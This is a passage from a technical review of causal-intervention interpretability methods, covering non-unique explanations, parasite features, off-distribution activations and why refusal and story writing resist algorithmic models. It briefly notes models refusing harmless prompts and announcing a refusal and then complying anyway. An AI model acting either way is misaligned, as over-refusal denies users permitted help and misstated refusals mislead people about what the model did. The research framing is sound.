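Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. XOR can be built from simpler logical operations in many ways, for example:

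*(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)*

*(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)*

Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such formulas that a network of this depth could implement. They tested just two algorithms, searching every group of neurons for those that behaved like the intermediate variables. They found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. These alignments used whole neurons without any rotation, so an overly flexible rotation can't have caused the perfect scores.

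They also worked in the opposite direction, looking for circuits first and then interpreting them. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations as a set of logical operations, which makes about 45,500 explanations.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments grew from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four operations.

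They couldn't repeat the full count on larger networks, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of one that classified handwritten digits as zeros or ones.

The XOR results probably exaggerate the problem for a task like addition. Two true-or-false inputs have only four combinations, so there are 16 pairs of base and source on which an explanation can fail, compared with 65.6 million for two-digit sums. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two different groups of neurons as two conflicting explanations. Some of these explanations may be compatible, since a network can compute a value in one layer and pass it on to the next. This possibility doesn't account for the more important result that two different algorithms both scored 100% on the same network.

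Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who wants only to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Physicists, similarly, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. A researcher who wants to predict Llama's answer after a swap can likewise use any high-level model that predicts it correctly.

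"Llama adds by carrying" is a claim about which algorithm the network uses, and it is unsupported if a causal model without a carry scores equally well. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always help. Méloux and colleagues question rejecting a completely different explanation just because it has one more component. They would prefer stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to justify the parts of the network it leaves out, or to satisfy several criteria at once.

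A researcher can check whether the carry has this problem by running the same search for every rival model, with the same type of map and the same input pairs, and reporting every model that passes. Repeating the search from different random starting points would also show whether it keeps finding the same directions.

### Swapping along a direction the network ignores

A swap can also work through a mechanism that the network never uses in normal operation. For example, a network might add correctly by a method that doesn't involve a certain site. Activations at that site have components along two directions. The first component is 1 for sums with a carry and −1 for sums without, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for every sum, but later layers would add 10 to the answer if it were 1 and subtract 10 if it were −1.

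Neither direction has anything to do with how the network adds. But DAS can choose the diagonal between them, and then the swap measures the difference between source and base along the diagonal and adds it back along the diagonal:

| | First direction | Second direction | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 27 + 64 | 1 | 0 | 91 |
| Source, 18 + 11 | −1 | 0 | 29 |
| Base, first direction swapped | −1 | 0 | 91 |
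| Base, second direction swapped | 1 | 0 | 91 |
| Base, diagonal swapped | 0 | −1 | 81 |

Swapping the diagonal gives the answer that the carry model predicts on every pair, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%. The diagonal's first component detects the carry and its second changes the answer, but the network does not connect the two without the swap.

Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion. According to *Parasite Features*, they argue that such an explanation is unfaithful because it relies on a direction that has no effect on the output.

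Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a genuine variable can also lie partly in a direction that has no effect on later layers. Suppose another network's activations are 1 in both directions for sums with a carry and −1 in both for sums without, and later layers read the carry only from the second direction. Swapping activations along the diagonal would again swap the carry correctly, and half of the diagonal would again lie in a direction that has no effect. But the explanation would be right, because this network stores the carry at the site and uses it.

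So finding a component that later layers don't use isn't enough to prove an explanation wrong. A more useful check is to swap only the component they do use. In the second network, this changes the answer from 91 to 81. In the first, the answer stays at 91 because the second direction is 0 for every sum.

According to Méloux and colleagues, another part of the reply is that the directions DAS finds still let researchers predict and manipulate the network. They consider the dispute resolved once everyone says what their explanations are for. That works if the aim is control, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know how the network normally adds, because the diagonal controls the answer perfectly in a network that doesn't use it.

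### Parasite features

The illusion requires a direction that is silent on every normal input, which might be rare. *Parasite Features* describes a more general version that doesn't need one. It requires only two directions:

- A discriminative direction separates inputs that have some feature from inputs that don't.
- A steering direction changes the output in a predictable way when someone pushes the activations far enough along it.

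The network may use the discriminative direction and the steering direction for unrelated purposes. If an alignment map links them, so that a difference along the first produces a change along the second, the swap will make it look as if the network had a variable connecting the feature to the output. The researchers call this a parasite feature.

In one thought experiment, a language model correctly writes "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. A neuron is then added that records whether the subject is male or female. It has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't change the model's behaviour. But an alignment map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb. A swap from "the woman" to "the man" would then change "is" to "are", as though the model made verbs agree with gender.

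*Parasite Features* proves that this is possible under fairly mild conditions. The discriminative direction must separate the two kinds of input completely, and the steering direction must control the output once the activations pass a threshold. The two directions must not be parallel. Inputs of the same kind must also be close together along the discriminative direction, relative to their distance from the threshold. Otherwise, a push strong enough to change the output between kinds could also change it within a kind. Under these conditions, some invertible linear map gives the false explanation an IIA of 100%, whether or not the network connects the feature to the output.

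Linear maps are riskier than rotations because they can amplify small differences. In the first network above, suppose the carry is only 0.1 or −0.1 along the first direction. Swapping the diagonal then moves the second direction by only 0.1, which may be too little to change the answer. A linear map can instead multiply the difference of −0.2 along the first direction by five and add the result, −1, along the second, which makes the answer 81 again.

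Restricting the map to rotations reduces the danger of parasite features, because a rotation has to read and write along the same direction and can't amplify anything. A second theorem shows that a rotation can still produce a parasite feature, but only if the two kinds of input are already far apart compared with the activations' range along the steering direction.

### Making verbs agree with gender

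The researchers then looked for parasite features in real models, using maps only slightly more general than rotations. Each map rotates the activations and then linearly transforms the first two coordinates. The swap replaces just one coordinate.

The first experiment used a rule that no English speaker follows. Under this rule, a sentence with a male subject continues with a singular verb, as in "The man next to the counter is", and a sentence with a female subject continues with a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". The model was Pythia-1b, which handles ordinary agreement well and would not be expected to have learned this rule.

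On held-out sentences, swaps found with the freer map strongly changed the verb in the predicted direction at many layers, as measured by the log odds-ratio. Swaps found with rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect.

Tests on two other models show that the freer map doesn't always score much higher than a rotation. In Qwen2-1.5b, its best swap had a log odds-ratio of 2.83, compared with 2.03 for a rotation. In GPT-2 medium, the figures were 2.46 and 2.53, so a rotation did just as well at finding a rule that the model almost certainly doesn't follow. The researchers suggest that rotations may be finding parasite features there, but didn't investigate further.

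Testing on new vocabulary doesn't necessarily expose a parasite feature. In another experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B for the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding." They trained the map to make the sentiment depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment, and to ignore the adjectives. When they tested it on nouns and adjectives that weren't in its training data, swaps between the two topics still raised the target label's probability relative to the other label by a factor of 37, on average. This makes sense, because a new word for a meal will still lie on the food side of the discriminative direction.

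### A carry that Llama doesn't need

Nobody would claim that Pythia makes verbs agree with gender, so that parasite feature is unlikely to mislead anyone. The carry could more easily mislead, because it is a plausible hypothesis that researchers have proposed and tested. Rotations had failed to align it well in Llama 3.1 8B, but with the freer map, *Parasite Features* found a single coordinate that behaved very much like a carry. The best results came at layer 20, on the last token of the prompt.

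The researchers then ran three further checks. Without these, they could easily have reported that Llama has a carry and that earlier work had missed it because its maps were too simple.

They first removed the two-dimensional subspace that contained the supposed carry and let Llama add as usual. Its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces at the same layer left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The supposed carry therefore mattered only slightly more than a random subspace, if at all. If Llama had needed it for every sum with a carry, accuracy on all 8,100 sums would have dropped to about 55%.

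The researchers accept that Llama may still use the subspace despite the small drop, because other parts of the network may have compensated for the removal.

Adding or removing a carry should change the answer by 10, but they next trained the same kind of map to change it by other amounts. With a target change of 3, for instance, swapping from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should turn 91 into 88. No sensible method of addition works like this, yet the maps reached at least 96.6% accuracy for every amount from 1 to 9.

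This is probably the most convincing of the three checks. The map can evidently connect "this sum has a carry" to almost any change in the answer, so its success with 10 isn't evidence that Llama makes that connection.

Finally, they moved the activations of test prompts to points all over the two-dimensional subspace and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but all of them lay in an area where the answer stayed correct. The answer rose or fell by 10 only when the activations moved along the other diagonal. The direction that distinguished sums with a carry from those without was therefore at right angles to the direction that changed the answer.

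For comparison, the same kind of map for genuine subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b showed singular subjects already in the area that produced singular verbs, and plural subjects in the area that produced plural ones. The same direction could be used both to detect the subject's number and to control the verb.

The argument that the carry is a parasite feature is still partly informal, because the two directions must be causally independent, which the researchers say is hard to define precisely in a neural network. For gender and verb number, the meanings alone make a connection implausible. But a carry and a change of 10 are related in arithmetic, so the argument depends on the three checks. Llama might also have a genuine carry somewhere else, perhaps in a non-linear form. The high score for this one doesn't show that it does, and the results fit well with Llama adding by using cycles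 instead of a carry.

The removal test and the false-target test are both easy enough to run routinely when testing a carry. The removal should be compared with removing random subspaces of the same size. The false-target test only requires changing the counterfactual labels.

### Activations the network never produces

An interchange intervention inserts only values that the network produces in normal operation, but the resulting combination of values may be new. In the illusion described above, the swap left the second direction at −1, a value that no sum produces.

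Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how easily this happens. If the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc, combining the horizontal value of its rightmost point with the vertical value of its highest point gives a point outside the disc, about 1.4 times as far from the centre as the edge. They prove that the same problem arises for every shape except a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates.

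They also compared activations before and after an intervention in practice, for three common methods, including the Boundless DAS method that Wu and colleagues had applied to Alpaca. They used the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one cloud of points has to move to become another. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other.

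This doesn't make the results wrong. Some differences are harmless, such as those in directions that later layers ignore. Similarly, if a later layer checks only whether a value is positive, replacing 2 with 5 doesn't affect the output, even if 5 never normally occurs together with the other activations.

Whether a change is harmless also depends on the claim. A change that later layers cancel out doesn't matter to a claim about the network's answer, but it could matter to a claim about what happens in one of those layers.

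Other differences do affect the conclusion, because they activate parts of the network that would normally stay silent. Grant and colleagues give a small example with four activations, *h1* to *h4*, that feed into three units:

*u1 = ReLU(0.75 × h1 + 0.25 × h2 + 0.5 × h4 − 0.5)*

*u2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)*

*u3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)*

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The network answers A if the three units add up to more than 0, and B otherwise. There are two natural inputs of each class. The intervention here isn't a swap. It adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B input to turn it into an A:

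| | *h1* to *h4* | *u1*, *u2*, *u3* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| Second A input | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| First B input | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| Second B input | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| First B input, altered | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| Second B input, altered | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

The answers for both B inputs change to A, as intended. But the first one changes only because of *u3*, which is 0 on every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the answers would think that the intervention had used the network's normal way of recognising an A.

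Such a change can also have effects that don't show up in the test. Grant and colleagues add a third possible answer, C, and a context value that later layers use. When the context value is below 0.75, the altered first B input still gives A. At 0.9 it gives C, although no natural input would give C at that value. Similarly, a carry swap that works perfectly on "27 + 64 =" might cause strange answers in a word problem, and nobody would notice without testing word problems too.

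### Keeping swaps close to normal activations

To address this, Grant and colleagues penalise unusual activations while learning the alignment map. For each swap, they find natural inputs whose variables already have the values the swap is meant to produce. They average these inputs' activations and train the map to bring the swapped activations close to that average.

For the carry, take the swap from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64. Afterwards, the carry should be 0, the last digit should still be 1, and the tens digits should still add up to 8. The sums 30 + 51 and 40 + 41 have exactly these values, so their activations can contribute to the average. The new training objective adds this penalty to the usual one:

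*total loss = DAS loss + weight × distance from the average natural activations*

In the Boundless DAS experiment, giving the penalty a small weight brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering the IIA. If the weight is large, the map may keep activations close to normal but produce the predicted answers less often, so the researcher has to choose a weight that balances the two.

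Grant and colleagues also tried dropping the usual objective and applying the penalty only to the directions that hold the variables. On a small network that sorts artificial data into ten classes, the distance from natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the IIA stayed above 99%.

The penalty also helped the map carry over to new data. Maps learned with the penalty on some of the classes did better on the other classes than maps learned with ordinary DAS. Across these tests, maps that had produced more unusual activations in training tended to score worse on the new classes. This is a practical reason to care about unusual activations, though this evidence comes only from simple artificial data.

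Keeping interventions closer to natural activations lowers the risk of activating a hidden part of the network, but Grant and colleagues stress that some risk remains. They also have no general method for telling whether a particular difference from natural activations is harmful. They recommend reporting any differences that affect later layers and repeating the interventions in other contexts.

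For a carry swap, a researcher could compare the altered activations on 27 + 64 with the unaltered activations on 30 + 51 and 40 + 41, and check whether the swap activates any later neurons that are inactive on all ordinary sums. This would expose the illusion involving the silent direction. It might miss a parasite feature, because a steering direction can be active in normal use, and the swap may then produce activations like those that other inputs often produce. The removal test and the false target are still necessary even when the activations look normal.

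## Where open-ended behaviours fail to fit

All the tests described so far depend on a prediction such as 81, which exists only because someone could write down the carry model. For "it refuses harmful requests", a first attempt at a high-level model takes two lines:

*harmful = 1 if the request seeks help with causing harm, otherwise 0*

*reply = refusal if harmful is 1, otherwise compliance*

These look as simple as the carry equations, but the difficulties begin when a researcher tries to apply them to actual requests and replies.

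### Which requests to include

The input set for addition was 8,100 sums, but nobody can list every harmful request, so researchers have to sample. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, took prompts from two collections, sorted them by the 14 harm categories of a safety classifier, and kept those labelled unsafe. An explanation tested on their 200 prompts would cover requests that this classifier labels unsafe, and another classifier would give a different input set.

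The information requested doesn't determine whether a request is harmful either. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model two prompts asking for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. The model answered one in full and refused the other, whose wording was slightly more suspicious. Yuan and colleagues sort prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, but concede that intent can be "relatively subjective". One of their examples is "exploit this buffer overflow", which could come from an attacker or from someone testing their own software.

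It is also unclear which inputs to filter out as mistakes. Arithmetic determines the right answer to 27 + 64, but the right reply to a risky request depends on a policy, and policies change. Under OpenAI's earlier policy, a model was supposed to refuse anything that looked like a request for advice on wrongdoing. The later policy permits a broad overview of how car thieves work, which would have been a mistake under the earlier one, because the test is now whether the reply would make harm materially easier.

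### Telling a refusal from other text

Researchers then need a rule for deciding whether the reply is a refusal. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it contains "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or has fewer than 50 characters. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if the assistant declines the central request, but not if it attempts the request with warnings or reports that the request is impossible. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* classifies replies by whether they deliver what the user asked for, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway.

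These rules disagree about quite ordinary replies, such as the following invented ones:

| Reply | *Refusal Is Not Scored* | *Refusal-Gated Decoding* | *You Shouldn't Have Asked* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't condone theft, but here is how it works", then full instructions | Refusal | Not a refusal | Full compliance |
| A general overview without the usable details | Not a refusal | Probably not a refusal | Partial compliance or non-compliance |
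| "I can't open links, so I can't summarise that page for you" | Refusal | Not a refusal | Non-compliance |

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) would count the general overview as a refusal, because it leaves out the actionable details.

People usually agree on which replies are clear refusals but often disagree about partial ones. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators agreed on 97% of refusals but only 49% of partial refusals. Their overall agreement was still 96%, because 86% of the replies were refusals. Detailed instructions probably help. The two coders in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* agreed perfectly on whether 100 replies complied, but they also wrote the paper and had refined the categories over three practice rounds.

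Automatic judges, too, can determine fairly reliably whether a model refused, but not whether its other replies were harmful. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two judges agreed on whether Gemini had refused in 97.9% of 2,376 replies. But replacing one judge with the other raised the share of replies counted as unsafe compliance from 6.4% to 17.4%.

The cases in between also become more common when developers train for them. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. On the firework question, GPT-5 declined to give numbers but pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for equipment vendors, a reply for which the two-line model has no value.

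Some refusals may not come from the network. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, an error message indicated that a safety filter had blocked about 2% of the requests. If such a filter runs outside the network, no swap inside the network can explain its decisions.

### What "harmful" stands for

When two numbers are added, their digits determine the carry, but there is no comparable rule for computing harm from the words of a request. A researcher could label the requests by hand and take the labels as given, as Mueller and colleagues did with the correct options in their multiple-choice questions. This is legitimate, but the explanation then leaves out how the network recognises harm, which may be what people most want to know.

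The researcher also has to choose which values the variable can take. Harm could be yes or no, one of 14 categories, or a matter of degree. The right choice depends on which of these the network uses, and that seems to differ between networks.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied refusal using interchange interventions on 42 pairs of matched requests in OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model. Copying more of the activations that represent moral content from one request to the other had a growing effect on the model's moral judgments. The effect on refusal stopped growing at the level reached by copying a single direction for harm. A variable for harm therefore describes this model's refusals better than a broad variable for wrongdoing. But about three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral content, so a complete high-level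 causal model would need other variables that nobody has identified. In a less thorough comparison, Llama seemed to use broad moral content when it refused.

Harmfulness and refusal may also need separate variables. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent harmfulness at the instruction and refusal at a later token, and that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

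### What the network should write after a swap

In the two-line model, the reply depends on nothing except "harmful". Swapping that variable therefore always predicts the same kind of reply as the source's, and a site that held only the finished decision to refuse would pass. This is the weakness of the trivial model of addition. To get a more informative prediction, a researcher could add a second variable:

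*reply = refusal if harmful is 1 and excused is 0, otherwise compliance*

Here "excused" is 1 if the request gives an acceptable reason. Suppose the base asks for a bread recipe without giving a reason, and the source is a chemist's question about a dangerous reaction, which the network answers because the chemist states their job.

| | Harmful | Excused | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, bread recipe | 0 | 0 | Compliance |
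| Source, chemist's question | 1 | 1 | Compliance |
| Base with the source's "harmful" | 1 | 0 | Refusal |

The network normally answers both requests, so a refusal would be as informative as the answer 81 was for the carry.

Nobody has a rule for which reasons lead a network to answer a harmful request. If the researcher sets "excused" to 1 whenever the network answers one, the causal model's predictions for harmful requests can't be wrong, because the value of "excused" comes from the replies the model is supposed to predict.

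The prediction is also much less specific than a number. Suppose the network responds to the bread request with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The swap may have transferred only harmfulness, or the whole question without the chemist's reason, or it may have damaged the activations so badly that the network fell back on a stock phrase. A researcher can tell from the last digit of 81 that the rest of the sum survived the swap, but a stock refusal contains nothing from the base to check.

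A reply such as "I can't help you bake bread, because it could hurt someone" would be better evidence. But the high-level model doesn't predict that sentence, so the researcher would have to decide before running the swap that the reply must mention bread.

### Several mechanisms under one name

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 sets of prompts that models decline or should decline. Some are unsafe, some ask for abilities the model lacks, some leave out necessary information, and some are harmless but tend to be refused anyway. For each set, the paper computes the direction from the average activation on ordinary prompts to the average on prompts in the set.

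In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity between the directions for different kinds of refusal was typically 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The directions for unsafe requests were more similar to one another than to those for missing abilities or information. Joad and colleagues also found a core of internal features common to many kinds of refusal, so the different directions don't prove that the mechanisms are entirely separate.

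*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) gives more support to separate mechanisms in the same model. Strengthening one group of features made the model respond to ordinary prompts with safety language, and strengthening another produced what the paper calls "meta-style deflection". The effects at different layers fit two circuits better than two detectors feeding one shared refusal mechanism.

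Restricting the inputs to harmful requests would remove only some of this variety, because a model may respond to a harmful request by claiming that it lacks the ability. A single score for refusal could therefore combine several mechanisms, as Rai and colleagues' mixed circuit combined addition with entity binding.

### Story writing

Suppose the request is "Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper". Countless stories would be equally good, so there is no list of right answers and no way to filter out wrong ones. The high-level model might have a variable for the ending, but its values could be "happy" and "sad", the fate of the keeper, or the whole final scene. The ending may not be determined before the network starts writing.

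If the keeper is rescued in the base and drowns in the source, swapping the ending should produce a story in which the keeper drowns. A reader can check that, but the high-level model doesn't predict any other part of the story. The check would therefore also pass if the swap replaced the base's whole story with the source's.

The difficulties with refusal and story writing come down to four obstacles:

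| Obstacle | Refusal | Story writing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can list the outputs | Two classes cover the clear cases but not partial answers | Any classes are the researcher's choice |
| No counterfactual label for the text | "Refusal" is a label, but the same stock phrase fits any request | A label can cover one fact about the plot |
| Variables have no agreed values | Harm could be yes or no, a category or a degree | The ending could be a mood, an event or a scene |
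| Several mechanisms share a name | Harm, inability and missing information may work differently | Planning a plot and writing dialogue may work differently |

Solving one of these problems does not solve the others. A good codebook can define what counts as a refusal without defining which values the harm variable should take. Studying only refusals of unsafe requests reduces the number of mechanisms, but the text the model generates after an interchange intervention still has no label.

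### Sampling and long outputs

A language model in everyday use usually picks each token at random according to its probability, so the same request can get different replies. Suppose a model refuses a request half the time. If a researcher samples one reply before a swap and one after, a swap with no effect will still appear to change the outcome half the time.

Researchers can collect several replies per prompt and compare refusal rates. Yuan and colleagues graded four, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* used eight. But then the high-level model has to predict a rate, for example that the swap raises refusals from 5% to 80%. The two-line model predicts only "refusal" or "compliance". Always taking the most likely token avoids the problem, as it did for addition, but the explanation then covers only one of the many replies users might get.

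Long outputs cause a further problem because each word a language model produces depends on the words before it. If a swap changes the opening of a story from "The keeper" to "The storm", every later sentence may change as well. A researcher would then find it hard to tell which differences came directly from the swapped variable and which came from the new opening. The researcher could force the network to keep the original opening and check whether the later text still changes, but the network might never have produced that combination of opening and later text on its own.

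Exact agreement also becomes unlikely in a long text. If each token had an independent 99% chance of matching the prediction, all 300 tokens of a short reply would match only 5% of the time.

It is also harder to choose a site for the intervention. The second number in "27 + 64 =" is always in the same place, but the keeper's fate may appear at the 150th word of one story, at the 400th word of another, and nowhere in a third. For refusal, Reblitz-Richardson looked at the last token before the reply, a sensible place to look for the decision. But GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the decision could change during that reasoning.

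### How researchers narrow the task

Published studies mostly avoid these problems by choosing tasks with a single right output. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. Their method approximates a network's activations as a sum of item-role pairs, such as "polite" in the role of an adjective describing the object.

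They used the method to edit GPT-OSS's activations while it processed "The economists stopped the polite tourists". They subtracted the pair for "polite" as the object's adjective and added the pair for "polite" as the subject's adjective. GPT-OSS should then respond as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit in six tasks, it gave the predicted output 90.3% of the time on average.

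This is a strong result, but the tasks made such precise predictions possible. The arithmetic problems all had the form *a × b + c* or *a + b × c*, with numbers from −9 to 9. The language tasks were changing a sentence into the passive, changing its tense and turning it into a question. A small grammar generated every sentence with a subject, a verb and an object, and the researchers avoided words that GPT-OSS splits into several tokens. They also had to propose the possible roles themselves. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed only specific tasks, and expect that broader material will probably require a method that finds the items and roles automatically.

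Bucketing has a similar limit because, as Li and colleagues, who developed it, write, it depends on "a prior task construal". Someone must already have decided what the task is and proposed an explanation. They therefore describe bucketing as a structured search among programs, not a general solution to interpretability. Most of the hypotheses they tested had only one variable, and they expect large, well-explained buckets to be harder to find when several variables interact.

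*Programmable Semantic Interventions* argues that earlier methods apply only to behaviours for which someone can write an algorithm. Its alternative needs only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them, but that list may also be hard to write for an abstract variable.

### Is the behaviour undefined, or the method too narrow?

These difficulties could mean that "refusal" was never a well-defined behaviour. The same reply can count as a refusal in one study and as compliance in another, which makes it hard to say what an explanation of refusal should explain. If refusal is poorly defined, trying to write the high-level model has already been useful, because it shows that researchers have to divide refusal into more precise behaviours before they can explain it.

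A behaviour can still be real when its boundaries are vague. Annotators agreed on 97% of refusals, and it would be strange to call a model's refusal to help with a bombing undefined because people disagree about vendor checklists.

The opposite complaint is that requiring a high-level model replaces the original question with an easier one. Someone who wants to know how a network uses language, or why it refuses a request, instead learns how it turns sentences into the passive or what determines the first few words of its reply. Simpler tasks may be popular because they suit the method, whether or not they represent what people use language models for.

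Narrow results can still be true, and researchers can reasonably study a simple case first, as long as they claim no more than they tested. It also matters whether the explanation holds beyond the tested cases. Researchers can sometimes check this with swaps, as Huang and colleagues did for unfamiliar prompts.

The first diagnosis seems to fit refusal better. Much of the difficulty comes from grouping different behaviours under one name, and narrower versions, such as refusing outright to answer requests from a fixed list, are still worth explaining. The second diagnosis fits story writing better. People know what it means to write a story, but part of the task is that many different stories would do, and a high-level model that requires one right output leaves this out.

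### Many small heuristics

A behaviour may also have no short algorithm. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each favour certain answers. For instance, it classifies one neuron as favouring results from 4 to 6 and results that fit a certain digit pattern.

Refusal could work the same way. A network might check for 200 small cues, such as mention of a dangerous substance or a threatening tone, and refuse if at least 20 are present. Someone could write this down as a causal model, but it would have to list all 200 cues and how to detect each one, so it would not be a short explanation.

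Interchange interventions would also reveal little about any single cue. Adding one cue to a request with 12 cues gives 13, so the causal model predicts no change. An added cue would change an answer to a refusal only if the request had exactly 19 cues. The causal model would therefore predict no change for almost every swap, and a site unconnected with refusal would score close to 100%. The researcher would need to measure small changes in the probability of refusing instead.

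A short explanation might still be possible if the network adds up the cues at one site. The total could then be a single variable, and swapping it would have a large effect. If the cues influence the reply through separate routes, no such site exists. Reblitz-Richardson's results for OLMo-3 leave both possibilities open, since one direction for harm had a measurable effect but most of the influence on refusal came from elsewhere.

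Recent evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether a behaviour has one mechanism or several. Each of the dials that *Arithmetic in the Wild* found in Llama could look like a separate heuristic, but together they produce a sum that researchers can swap. Makou and colleagues' circuits for common and rare words are also probably one mechanism. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed three mechanisms to describe how a model retrieves a word from a list.

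McCoy and colleagues show that an orderly representation doesn't rule out heuristics. Editing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change GPT-OSS's answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. But they approximated how the network represents the problem, and left its later processing of that representation to future work. Later parts of the network could follow the order of operations or apply hundreds of small rules to the same orderly representation.

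## What can be stated when no algorithm can be written

When nobody can write an algorithm for a behaviour, researchers can still make weaker claims that an experiment could prove wrong. They give up the least by keeping the interchange intervention and dropping only the high-level model.

### Listing the answers

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) uses only the counterfactual label, such as 81 for a carry swap, and not the rules that produced it. Paolo Muratore and Mackenzie Mathis start from this observation in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. If only the label matters, a researcher can say how a swap should change the answer without writing an algorithm to compute it.

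They call such a statement a semantic program. It consists of a list of possible answers, one for each value of the variable, and a rule for how a swap should change the network's preferences among those answers.

In their example, the prompt says that coconuts are brown, asks what colour coconuts are, and offers four colours labelled X, C, P and A. The variable is the position of the correct option, so the list is simply the four labels in order. The researcher doesn't have to know which one is right. Suppose the network gives C a probability of 0.70 and each of the other labels 0.05. Two quantities follow:

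*declared mass = 0.70 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.85*

*reading for C = 0.70 / 0.85 = 0.82*

The declared mass is the share of the network's probability on the listed answers, so the remaining 0.15 is on other tokens. The reading is the fraction of that share on each answer, here 0.82 for the second position and 0.06 for each of the others.

Suppose a source question has the labels K, B, Q and D, and the network gives the fourth position a reading of 0.82. Under the simplest rule, the base takes over the source's reading, so after the swap A, the base's fourth label, should have 0.82 of the covered probability. If the swap had copied the source's letter instead, the network would answer D, so the program still distinguishes the two cases. A rule can also include a condition. For example, swapping a city's continent should change the answer only if the question asks about the continent.

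The declared mass is worth reporting for any test that compares a few chosen answers. In the earlier example with invented probabilities, a swap made 81 more likely than 91, but the most likely token was "The". The declared mass of the two sums fell from 0.91 to 0.55 after the swap, which would have alerted the researcher.

### Learning from the network's own answers

Muratore and Mathis learn a small set of directions by gradient descent, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does, but they pair the inputs at random and take the target from the network's own reading on the source. The loss has two parts:

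*loss = cross-entropy between the target and the reading after the swap − ln(declared mass after the swap)*

They leave out the second part for most tasks. They keep it for addition because an answer can take several tokens, and without it the network more often writes a number that isn't on the list.

The table gives the IIA at the best layer on the MIB benchmark.

| Variable | Llama, semantic program | Llama, DAS | Gemma, semantic program | Gemma, DAS |
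|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct option | 91% | 91% | 92% | 93% |
| The same, in science questions | 92% | 84% | 89% | 88% |
| Carry | 64% | 65% | 46% | 35% |
| City's continent | 77% | 83% | 80% | 85% |
| City's country | 63% | 64% | 60% | 67% |

The published DAS scores came from less training data and fewer training steps. With equal training on Gemma's multiple-choice questions, DAS reached 91.7% and semantic programs reached 89.0% to 92.0%, depending on how they treated the declared mass. The two methods therefore seem about equally good at this task, although only DAS needs a high-level model. The carry scores are as hard to interpret as the earlier ones.

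Semantic programs did worse on cities. The list for that task contains every continent, country and language in the data, and the network often spreads its probability thinly over them, so a target taken from the network is often indefinite too. When the question was about the continent, the network gave the correct entry the highest probability on only 43.8% of prompts.

Taking the target from the network has an advantage when the network is wrong. Muratore and Mathis tested this on school science questions, which no short algorithm can answer. Gemma 2 2B got 79.7% of the 2,241 training questions right. Muratore and Mathis trained the directions toward four different targets, then counted how often a swap made Gemma give the answer it had given to the source question.

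| Training target | All 589 test pairs | The 111 pairs where Gemma got the source wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's probabilities for the four options | 94.8% | 85.9% |
| Gemma's top answer with its probability, the rest spread evenly | 95.2% | 84.7% |
| Gemma's top answer, treated as certain | 92.9% | 79.3% |
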